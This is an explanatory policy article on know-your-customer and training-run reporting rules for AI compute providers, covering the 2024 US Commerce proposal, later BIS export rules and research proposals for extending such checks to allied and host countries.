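# Extending know-your-customer rules for compute providers to allied and host countries

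## Customer checks for rented computing power, and what extending them abroad means

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for compute providers legally require companies that rent out the processing power of AI chips to establish who their customers are. Some versions also require them to notify a government when a customer trains a very large AI model. Much of the idea was developed in the United States, where the Commerce Department proposed both requirements for American cloud companies in January 2024. A rule from the department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026 and makes the sale of chips to foreign data centers depend partly on how those data centers check their customers.

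Extending the duties abroad means getting operators outside the United States to carry them out. The fuller proposals also involve getting governments to share what they learn. The countries concerned are US allies and host countries, which are countries that have large data centers, whoever owns or uses those centers.

### From the chip to the user

Developers train the most advanced AI models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips. Many developers rent this capacity, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes to the large upfront cost of building it and to economies of scale. They usually rent it as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer gets raw computing capacity and decides what to run on it. A chatbot user is using a finished model on another company's machines, and the paper does not count the seller of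 that service as a compute provider.

Several companies can stand between the chip factory and the person who runs the AI model. One firm supplies about 86 percent of AI accelerators, the chips used to run these models, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia as the leading designer and describes the many firms that manufacture the chips and package them into boards and server racks. Nvidia's direct buyer may therefore be a server maker or a distributor, and Nvidia may never deal with the company that operates the machines.

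The servers go into a data center. Its owner may run the servers itself or act as a colocation operator, which supplies the building, power and cooling to tenants who own the machines. A colocation operator knows its tenants and can measure their electricity use, but it has no login to the servers and may not know who uses them. A tenant may be a cloud provider that rents out the capacity by the hour. A reseller may buy some of that capacity and sell it on, and the reseller's customer may rent it out again.

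| Link in the chain | Whom it deals with | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Server makers, distributors, large data-center companies | Who uses the chips after delivery |
| Colocation operator | The tenant that owns the servers | The tenant's customers |
| Cloud provider | The account holder, including payment details and hours of chip use | The customer's code and data; the people behind a reseller |
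| Reseller | Its own customers | Anyone to whom a customer sublets |
| Customer | Its own staff, clients and subtenants | What a subtenant runs |

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that one company often fills several of these roles; a cloud provider, for example, may also train models and distribute applications. Such a company can see more of the chain. Checks are harder when a property company owns the data centre, a local start-up owns the servers, a reseller in a third country sells the computing time and a newly registered company buys it. Each of the four can identify only the companies it deals with directly. A duty on any one of them reaches the end user only if it requires that company to ask about the next one in the chain.

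A developer that owns its data center has no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues want oversight to cover internal use as well, so that a company cannot avoid it by not counting itself as a customer.

### Who the customer is, and what the customer trains

Customer checks come from banking. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act and the later USA PATRIOT Act require banks to help the government find laundered money and terrorist funds. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending the practice to AI chips. It lists banks' legal duties: to identify each customer and the people who ultimately own it, assess the risk, examine risky customers more closely, keep monitoring, and report suspicious activity.

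Banking's record with such rules is mixed. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split their payments across days and accounts to stay under that limit, a practice bankers call structuring.

A know-your-customer (KYC) rule for computing power requires a provider to verify who its customer is, who owns that customer and, in stricter versions, what the customer will use the service for. The provider collects proof of incorporation, the names of directors and the identity of each beneficial owner, which under the American definition means anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. Egan and Heim expect most customers to have this information on hand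 already because their banks ask for it. Providers can check the answers against government registries.

A training-run report is a notice to a government that a customer is training, or plans to train, a model above a set size. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes the report's contents under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal: the expected computing power, the start and end dates, information about the model, and the customer's cybersecurity practices. The cybersecurity information includes past breaches that could give thieves access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

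An example shows why a government might want both KYC checks and training-run reports. Suppose a well-known drug company, with audited accounts and publicly listed directors, rents 10,000 chips for three months and trains a model that turns out to be good at designing pathogens. A shell company with no traceable owner rents eight chips from the same provider for a weekend and renders a cartoon. A KYC check would clear the drug company and flag the shell company. A training-run report would bring the drug company to a regulator's attention but would not cover the shell company's harmless rendering.

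Identification therefore mainly helps enforce export controls, which depend on whether a particular company may use American technology, while reporting mainly helps with safety oversight, since a government can hardly ask about the testing of a model it doesn't know exists. A report shows how much computing power was used, which is only a rough guide to danger. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing much computing power, and a threshold based on computing power misses them.

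The duties also differ in how well a provider can verify the information they require. Providers already know the number and type of chips a customer uses, and for how many hours, because they bill on that basis. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably also tell large-scale training from inference (running a finished model) by watching how the hardware behaves. They think a provider would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data to establish what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to prevent them from seeing that code and data. Allison and Triolo expect cloud companies to rely on what customers tell them for the more sensitive parts of a training-run report.

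### Measuring computing power: FLOP and TPP

Rules of this kind need a threshold, and two different units turn up in them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, strictly a floating-point operation, and the total number of FLOP used in training measures the size of a training run:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running time

A thousand chips that each perform 300 trillion operations per second would carry out about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP in 30 days at full speed. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so the total would be lower. FLOP/s, the speed of the hardware, is easy to confuse with FLOP, the accumulated total.

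Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a single chip. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. In practice, one can multiply the trillions of operations per second listed on the manufacturer's data sheet by the bit length. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

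Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of a group of chips, so the thousand chips above have an aggregate TPP of 4.8 million. The November 2026 rule sets its threshold at 12 million, or about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for that conversion.

FLOP measures the total computation performed, while TPP measures the chips' processing capacity. The thousand chips have the same aggregate TPP whether they run for an hour or a year, but their FLOP total grows as they run. A provider can check a TPP limit against the contract when the customer signs. To apply a FLOP threshold, it has to keep counting, and its count will miss any part of the job the customer runs elsewhere. A customer could therefore stay under the threshold by splitting a job among providers, similar to structuring in banking, where people split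 deposits to avoid reporting requirements.

### The gap at the border, and three ways to close it

If only American providers have to check their customers, a customer who wants to avoid the checks can rent the same computing power elsewhere. An operator in Malaysia or the Gulf may have identical Nvidia chips and no obligation to ask its customers anything.

American export controls of October 2022, which Washington expanded a year later, stopped Nvidia from selling its most advanced chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from renting them, as Allison and Triolo observed. The law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that restricted companies could still use the chips remotely by renting capacity in third countries, some of them in Southeast Asia.

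The safety oversight argument for extending customer checks abroad is more of a forecast. Heim and colleagues expect AI work to move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. Egan and Heim add that a US-only scheme would drive away customers who value privacy.

It is hard to say how much computing capacity American providers do not control. Allison and Triolo put Amazon, Microsoft and Google at about two-thirds of the world IaaS market in 2024, and *Artificial Intelligence* gives the three largest cloud companies 63 percent of cloud infrastructure. Both figures cover all cloud services, so they are weak evidence about AI chips. Nvidia's dominance matters more here, because an operator beyond the reach of American cloud law very probably still uses chips from an American company, and American export law can apply to those chips abroad.

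Countries could extend the duties through parallel national laws, with each country binding the operators on its own territory. Banking works like this. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989, issues 40 recommendations that its members write into domestic law. Allison and Triolo sketch a counterpart for AI in which developers report to their own governments and governments exchange selected information on agreed criteria. American cloud companies would only confirm that a developer had filed its notice. Malaysia is the main example of a host country that makes its own rules. The country's trade minister said in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, that data centers there will have to disclose their power use and imports of GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip. The European Union and the United Kingdom could also write such laws, but neither has copied the American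 model.

The United States can also attach the duty to the chips. An exporter then has to satisfy BIS about the buyer's customer checks, and the buyer has to carry out those checks or go without the hardware; the host country's parliament need not act at all. There are three main examples:

- The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and offered data centers special authorizations with security conditions, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* sets out. BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.
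- In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened China to case-by-case licences for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200. Among the conditions, the recipient must run "rigorous" KYC procedures against unauthorized remote access, and the applicant must list remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
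- Under the November 2026 rule, BIS expects exporters to hold records of a foreign data center's KYC checks. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough information, the exporter has to resolve that warning sign before it ships, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Governments can also make bilateral agreements in which a host country promises that its operators will check their customers, and perhaps that it will pass on what they find, in return for access to chips. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are examples of such host countries.

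These routes can overlap. A bilateral promise may need a domestic statute to carry it out, and chip licences can help enforce both. Egan and Heim wanted Washington to begin with diplomacy, but noted that it could ultimately enforce foreign schemes by threatening to withhold chips. The choice of route also affects who holds the records. Under a national law, they go to the host country's regulator. Under a condition on chips, they go to the exporter and, through the licence application, to BIS. Under a bilateral agreement, they go wherever the two governments agree.

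## The American model: the cloud identification rule proposed in 2024

The American rule began as a measure against hackers. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to require American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and attack infrastructure, then moving to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some could rent through foreign resellers that might keep no record of who their customers were.

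President Biden extended the rules to AI with Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023. It directed Commerce to require a report whenever a foreign person uses an American cloud to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. It also directed Commerce to make American providers ensure that their foreign resellers verify customers. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) trace the order to the emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama declared in 2015, which was also the legal basis for the earlier order. That basis probably explains why the reporting requirement covers only foreign customers and only models that could help with cyberattacks.

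Commerce combined the two orders in one proposal, published it on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April.

### Checking the customer

The duties fall on any American person or company that offers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), including American resellers. Commerce defined the service broadly enough to include free trials, proxy services and content delivery networks. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers do not count as American providers. It is unclear how the rule would treat a customer in Frankfurt who contracts with the German arm of an American cloud company. The German arm might count as a reseller of its parent's service, but none of the proposal's worked examples covers such a case.

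Each provider would write and follow a customer identification programme. *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, likens it to the anti-money-laundering programmes that American financial institutions run. The provider would first work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are American. If they are, the rest of the rule would not apply to the account. A Delaware company in which a foreigner holds 25 percent would not be exempt.

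From a foreign customer, or a foreign beneficial owner, the provider collects at least:

- the full legal name or, for a company, every name it trades under;
- the address, the places from which the customer will use the service and, for a company, the jurisdiction of incorporation and the beneficial owners;
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet address;
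- an email address and a telephone number;
- the internet (IP) addresses the customer uses to reach or administer the account, with the date and time of each access.

The 2021 order (Federal Register, 2021) also listed a national identification number. Commerce dropped it after commenters persuaded the department that checking such numbers would be burdensome and unnecessary.

The provider then verifies the answers, with documents or by other methods, until it has a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Commerce let each provider choose its methods according to its size and risks. The programme has to set out when a provider that cannot verify a customer refuses the account, allows restricted use while it keeps checking, or closes the account. The provider keeps its records for two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

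These checks cover only identity. The general programme does not require providers to ask what customers want the computing power for, or to refuse anyone because of nationality. A Chinese AI company that gave its true name and owners could have kept renting chips under this rule. For export control, the proposal would have given officials information to use elsewhere, but it would not have closed the rental gap by itself.

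The proposed rule would also have required each provider to certify its programme to Commerce before serving foreign customers and again every year, attesting that it had updated the programme for new services and new threats. In the first certification, the provider would have described its tools for verifying customers and detecting large training runs, listed its foreign resellers, and stated how many foreign accounts it had been unable to verify and when it would close each one. Commerce could have inspected the written programme, assessed compliance and requested an audit. Providers would have had about a year after a final rule to comply.

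### Binding resellers abroad

The proposal would have affected foreign companies through their contracts with American ones. A provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme that met the American standards. The provider would collect each reseller's details for the yearly certification. If evidence emerged that a reseller had no working programme, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the account. It would have 30 days to end the relationship once it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem.

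The proposed rule doesn't require foreign parliaments to act or American regulators to inspect companies in Jakarta or Dubai. The American provider supervises those companies because it faces the penalties. Penalties could reach $250,000 per violation (before inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Wilful violations could bring a $1 million fine and, for individuals, 20 years in prison.

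The rule would not cover an operator in Malaysia that buys its own Nvidia servers, because that operator does not resell anyone's cloud. It is less clear how the rule would apply to longer chains of resellers. The proposal's introduction describes a foreign reseller as one that holds an account with an American provider, which would make a second reseller a customer of the first. The first reseller would have to identify the second but might have no duty to ask who the second reseller's customers are. The definition in the rule's text is looser, and a final version could have settled the point.

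### Reporting a training run

A provider would have to report a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model. Commerce defined this as a large AI model that meets two requirements. It must have the technical conditions of a "dual-use foundation model", or other technical features of concern, and it must have capabilities that could aid cyberattacks, such as finding software vulnerabilities, deceiving people into giving up passwords or choosing targets. A dual-use foundation model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk.

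A provider can't test for those capabilities before the model exists. Commerce therefore planned to publish binding technical conditions in later interpretive rules, which it could update as the technology changed. It suggested that these might include a threshold for the computing power used in training, but the proposal gives no number. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, another law firm's summary, warns that the definition could capture every sufficiently large model. A threshold based only on computing power would have done so, and the cyber wording would have made little practical difference. Under a narrower test, a foreign drug company's pathogen-design model could have fallen outside the definition, since designing pathogens is not a cyberattack.

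The report would include much the same identifying data about the customer as the identity check. It would also include the details of the run and the customer's cybersecurity described earlier, the type of AI chip, and any serious breaches from the last four years. Commerce could ask for more information if it saw a national security concern.

| Event | Action required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
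| A foreign customer makes a deal to train a covered model | The US provider reports to Commerce | 15 days from the deal, or from learning of it |
| The customer makes the deal with a foreign reseller | The reseller reports to the US provider, which reports to Commerce | 15 days for the reseller; 30 days from the deal for the provider |
| Commerce asks for more information about a report | The US provider answers | 15 days |
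| The provider learns that a report was wrong | The provider corrects it | 15 days |
| Commerce asks for a reseller's written identification programme | The US provider hands it over | 10 days |

Suppose a Brazilian company signs a contract on 1 March with a Singaporean reseller of an American cloud, and both know that the planned model meets the technical conditions. The reseller has until 16 March to tell the American provider, which has until 31 March to tell the Commerce Department. The department would have a month's notice if training starts in May, but it may learn of a run that starts on 2 March four weeks after it begins. The proposal includes no waiting period and gives the department no power to approve or refuse a run.

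Commerce borrowed its definition of knowledge from export law, where knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and where officials can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. The proposed rule's worked examples show how far the reporting duty would extend. An American company that invests in a foreign developer partly with cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe the developer would use them to train a covered model. A training run that starts small would become reportable if later changes made the model a covered one. If an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in a colocation operator's building, the company doing the training would file the report, not the operator.

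The reporting provisions do not require anyone to add up a customer's runs across providers, so a job that a developer split among several clouds might have gone unreported.

### Exemptions and special measures

Commerce could excuse a provider from the identification programme if it had a good enough programme against abuse. The provider would have to identify warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, monitor for and respond to them, and supervise its resellers. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the anti-abuse programme. Before granting an exemption, the Secretary of Commerce would consult the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs and consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in an industry group for sharing threat data.

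An American provider could request the same exemption for a particular foreign reseller. This was the main way the proposal could recognise good practice abroad, but it applied to one company at a time. A country could not exempt its resellers by passing its own customer-check law, since the proposal contains no procedure for recognising another country's rules as equivalent. The Secretary could also revoke an exemption at any time. Exempt providers would still have to report training runs. A company with excellent abuse controls may have a customer training a very large model, and the government would not learn of it through those controls.

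Under the proposal's punitive special measures, the Secretary could prohibit or restrict accounts for foreign persons in a foreign jurisdiction if a significant number of people there were offering American cloud services that hackers used, or were themselves renting such services for hacking. The Secretary could do the same to a single foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. A measure would lapse after 365 days without a published extension. Under the proposal's introduction, measures take effect 30 days after publication, but under the rule's text, providers have at least 180 days before they must act. A final rule would have had to resolve this inconsistency.

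In judging a jurisdiction, the Secretary would have to consider whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two governments gather evidence for each other, and how successful American investigators have been in getting information there. A government that shared records with American police would therefore have a better chance of keeping its companies' access. However, the trigger for special measures is cybercrime, and the section on them contains no power to restrict a country merely because a foreign developer trained a powerful model through that country's resellers.

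### Objections and replies

The Commerce Department took comments on the 2021 order before AI training was added to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarised and answered those 21 comments in the 2024 proposal. It grouped them by subject and did not name the commenters, so readers can't tell from the summary which comments came from abroad.

Two days after Trump signed the 2021 order, the law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the order could expand the government's ability to track internet users. Commenters asked Commerce to respect the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy law, and to avoid disrupting talks on international data flows. Others wanted the department to help police recover domain-registration data that had become harder to obtain since the GDPR. Commerce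 replied that it had tried to keep the rule consistent with those laws, either because they did not protect the information or because an exemption applied, but it did not say which exemption. A European reseller would have needed a more precise answer before sending a customer's card number and access logs to an American company for delivery to an American government department.

Commenters persuaded Commerce to leave out foreign subsidiaries, arguing that extending the duties to them would go beyond the 2021 order. But the 2023 order then added foreign resellers, on which commenters in 2021 had seen no proposal. A foreign reseller's business would have depended on an American provider's judgment of its customer identification programme and on the US government's view of its country. That gives governments already uneasy about relying on American cloud companies a reason to favour domestic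 ones.

Some commenters told Commerce that the threat of special measures would drive foreign customers to providers based outside the United States. Commerce responded by requiring the Secretary to weigh any significant competitive disadvantage to American providers before choosing a measure. This addresses the rare case in which Washington restricts a country, but it does little about customers who prefer not to hand over ownership records and can rent the same chips from a non-American operator.

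Other commenters doubted that the checks would catch anyone, because competent hackers know how to get around identity verification. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, took a similar position in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), which endorsed the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American clouds but argued that flaws in the proposed methods would make them ineffective. The objection is strongest in the case of someone who needs one cheap server for a week and has a stolen card. A developer that wants thousands of chips for months has to move a lot of money and negotiate with sales staff, which gives a provider more to check, though a well-funded front company could still pass.

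The Bureau of Industry and Security put the annual cost to American companies between about $271,000 and $171.7 million, mainly because it did not know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. It priced an identity check at $39 and assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. A large cloud company that opened 100,000 would pay $3.9 million at that price, which a company of that size could afford. The totals exclude the cost of foreign resellers' own programmes, which Commerce expected the resellers to bear. It could not estimate how many there were. To limit the burden at home, Commerce let American resellers adopt their supplier's programme, but it refused to exempt small firms as a class because hackers could then use those firms to gain access.

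### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the cloud rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. That is weak evidence of the rule's status in late 2026, and Commerce may since have finalised it, withdrawn it or left it pending.

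Revoking Biden's Order 14110 removed the source of the training-run reports and of the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers. It left in place Order 13984, which Trump signed in 2021 and which is the source of the customer checks by American providers, the exemptions for those providers and the special measures. The proposed rule's formal list of legal authorities includes Order 13984 but not Order 14110, so Commerce could try to finish the identification part on its original basis. It might even keep some of the reseller checks, because Order 13984 refers to verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee". Training-run reports would be harder to keep, because Commerce no longer has a presidential instruction to require them and would have to find authority in the emergency-powers statute or in Order 13984, which was written to address hacking.

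## What researchers have proposed for allies and host countries

Three months before the Commerce Department published its cloud proposal, Egan and Heim suggested a scheme that would cover fewer customers than the department's, only those who use enough computing power to train a leading AI model. It would also reach more countries, by asking other governments to adopt matching rules. Later proposals keep the threshold and add stronger ways to get countries to join, such as an international agency and a ban on chip sales to countries outside the scheme.

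### Checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim suggest starting the threshold at the computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so only a handful of models would reach it. A customer whose contract exceeds the threshold would go through the checks before getting access. If a customer buys capacity gradually, the provider would set warnings at, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and cut off access at 100 percent if the checks were still incomplete.

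The customer would prove its identity and ownership, describe in general terms what it wants the computing power for, and give details of anyone it sublets to. The provider would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched an official "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include being on the Entity List (foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods), directors with ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need. An established developer from an allied country could therefore train a model above the threshold without being reported to the US government. The scheme mainly checks customers, and it would serve safety oversight less well than a duty to report every large training run.

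Egan and Heim would bar companies on the Entity List from renting compute above the threshold without a licence, but they oppose cutting off all Chinese customers. A cloud provider can end a rental at any time, while the United States cannot recall an exported chip. They also expect a complete ban to push Chinese developers towards their own chips or providers elsewhere.

Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) answered a BIS request for comments on remote access to controlled chips with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which adopts the threshold in President Biden's order of that October, 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run of that size would take about 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 60 days at 40 percent of their top speed. At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost about $350 million. If the drug company in the earlier example rented 10,000 H100s for three months, it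 would reach only about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and escape the checks. Heim and Egan also ask Commerce to cover models whose dangers are unrelated to hacking, but that would not help with a model below the threshold.

For smaller customers, researchers have proposed that American providers tell the Commerce Department every six months the total AI computing power they have contracted to each region. A sudden rise in small Chinese contracts might mean that developers were splitting up large jobs to avoid the checks, or that they were sending small jobs abroad to free chips at home for training.

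The comment also explains how a provider might recognise training without reading the customer's code. Chips that train a model exchange large amounts of data with each other in regular bursts and send little outside the cluster. Chips that run a finished chatbot send steady traffic to many users' addresses, and demand may dip at night. If a customer had promised a chatbot but its chips showed the training pattern, the provider would have reason to ask for an explanation.

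### What partner governments would do

Egan and Heim want partner governments to run an "aligned" scheme for their own providers. They would focus diplomacy on countries with many data centers, and they discuss Europe, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. The later comment adds Singapore and South Korea. Neither list includes Malaysia or any Gulf state, though Malaysia and some Gulf states have become more relevant as host countries since 2023.

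They suggest a different argument for each government, based on its position in 2023. Japan saw little need for more AI regulation but had worked with Washington on chip controls, so they expect security to be a more persuasive argument there than safety. They would emphasize to the European Union, which was still negotiating its AI Act, that compliance costs would be low. They expect the United Kingdom to be especially sensitive to any burden on innovation. Microsoft had already called for customer checks on advanced AI computing and could make the case to governments like Britain's.

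In the longer term, Egan and Heim want an intergovernmental organisation modelled on banking's Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with inadequate safeguards and calls on its members to examine customers from those countries more closely. A similar body for computing could do the same for host countries that don't supervise their providers. Egan and Heim say it could also share information about risks, but they leave open which customer records governments would exchange.

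The comment treats the threat to withhold chips as a measure to hold in reserve, which might be justified if there is evidence that developers are moving to less regulated countries. Heim and Egan expect that movement to be slow at first because data-protection laws and the advantage of nearby servers tie customers to a region. They also worry that American providers might transfer their overseas data centers to foreign companies to avoid American rules.

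Heim and colleagues propose a larger role for providers, who would secure their customers' models against theft, keep records of use, verify what customers tell regulators, and in some cases refuse service to enforce the rules. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding. Heim and colleagues would also require checks on domestic customers above the threshold, whereas the American order covered only foreign ones. Allies would probably accept the scheme more readily if American companies faced the same checks.

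Heim and colleagues acknowledge that foreign governments have reasons to hesitate. If an allied health ministry rents servers from an American company, it may not want that company to keep records for American regulators. They say a lasting international framework has to address such concerns, and leave the incentives for joining to further research.

International law might already impose some of the obligation. Under the principle of due diligence, a state must take reasonable steps to stop people from using its territory to harm other states. Luo (2026) applies the principle to AI-enabled "grey-zone" operations (hostile acts short of the use of force) and proposes oversight of computing power as the practical way to implement it. The principle doesn't specify a FLOP threshold or what must be reported, so a host country could accept it and still disagree with the United States about what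 it requires.

### Making chip imports depend on membership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) uses the nuclear industry as a model for governing AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts nuclear exports to countries that don't comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield proposes an AI counterpart to each, with national regulation underneath them and a joint allied project alongside.

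National regulation would apply to training runs of about 10²⁶ FLOP or more. Developers would notify their government before starting such a run. Later they might need a risk assessment or even permission. The largest data centers would send auditors detailed, anonymised usage reports, so that a government could find out about unreported training runs. One method is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would show only that a chip is busy, which could mean an undeclared training run or just a chatbot, so the auditor would have to compare the result with other records.

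An International AI Agency would then set common standards, monitor whether companies and countries meet them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it to grow out of the network of government AI safety institutes that ten countries and the EU agreed to form in 2024. He thinks it is more likely to be made up of American allies than to include China. In time its inspectors might visit data centers.

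Belfield contrasts this agency with an International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023, which would certify whole jurisdictions. The choice matters a good deal to a host country such as Malaysia. With certification, its own regulator would supervise Malaysian operators and outsiders would judge the regulator, while Belfield's plan might let outsiders inspect the operators' sites. He describes the two as ends of a spectrum and accepts that it takes time to get countries to agree to inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, adopted its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s.

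The counterpart to the treaty is a Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country that failed to meet the agency's standards. Exports could resume once the country complied. Stockpiling chips would give a country little protection from the ban because new chips make old ones uncompetitive within a few years. Belfield argues that members would have their own reason to enforce the ban, since a "compute haven" with lax rules would undercut their companies as a tax haven undercuts their treasuries.

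He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent such limits. He also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and could look like an unfair division between countries that are allowed the technology and countries that are not. He replies that American export controls already create those incentives and affect the whole world market, while his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. His argument depends on the controls staying strict. That became less certain in January 2026, when Washington decided to consider licences for H200-class chips to China. A country has less reason to accept inspections if it can get good chips by negotiating with Washington directly.

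Belfield's fourth institution is a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would train the most advanced models together in highly secure facilities. He expects training to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and he thinks a joint project would be more legitimate and secure than one run by a technology giant or a single government. An allied country would gain a share in the project, and its officials could observe the largest training runs, so customer checks would matter mainly for smaller ones.

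### Checks as part of a pause

The most far-reaching plan is meant to stop dangerous training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "pause button" that would let authorities halt AI training above a set limit. National governments or an international regulator would require know-your-customer checks. Above a threshold, customers would have to document their projects and confirm that they comply with safety rules, and providers would have to refuse anyone they had not verified. The paper does not fix the limit, but it mentions that other proposals use 10²⁵ FLOP.

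Some of their other tools would work even in a country that stopped cooperating. Under "offline licensing", a chip could perform only a set amount of computation before it needed a new licence, and the authority could refuse to renew the licence if someone had moved the chip to a prohibited country. Manufacturers might add this to existing chips through a software update within about a year, but a well-resourced government could probably tamper with that version. Stronger protection requires new hardware. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume that the political will, institutions or mature technology already exist.

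In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose only measures that the United States could introduce in about a year. Exporters would use specialised software to search company filings for hidden links between a buyer and a restricted organisation. Auditors accredited by BIS could check the exporters' work and how much computing capacity cloud providers supply to customers. American law already applies to foreign firms that resell controlled chips, and BIS can fine them. But Avellar and Grunewald say that tracing chips through foreign companies' records may be impractical without formal cooperation between the United States and the governments concerned.

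| Proposal | Who has duties | Threshold | Who receives information | What a country risks by staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | American cloud providers, then providers in partner countries | Computation used for GPT-4 or Claude 2 | The US government, for high-risk customers | Possible loss of chip imports |
| Heim and Egan | The same | 10²⁶ FLOP | The Commerce Department, including regional totals | Tighter export controls if developers move there |
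| Belfield | AI developers and large data centers | About 10²⁶ FLOP | National governments, auditors, later an international agency | No large imports of the best chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Cloud providers, chip makers and chip owners | Open | National regulators or an international body | Export limits and refused chip licences |
| Avellar and Grunewald | Exporters and resellers | None based on training size | BIS or accredited auditors | Penalties for firms that break US law |

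### Whether a small group of countries is enough

All these plans assume that a few countries and companies control enough of the technology to make the rules effective. The evidence for this is strong in chip manufacturing. Belfield points out that many steps in the supply chain depend on a single company, and that these companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each type of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He thinks a useful chip registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

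It is much harder to say where the chips end up. Egan and Heim cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, which they consider enough for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, and Europe had about a quarter of all data centers. The range is wide, only a minority of the sites held AI chips, and the estimate predates much of the later building in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Sales figures may not show where the chips went either, because they record where buyers placed their orders. Heim and Egan noted with surprise that Singapore accounted for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2023.

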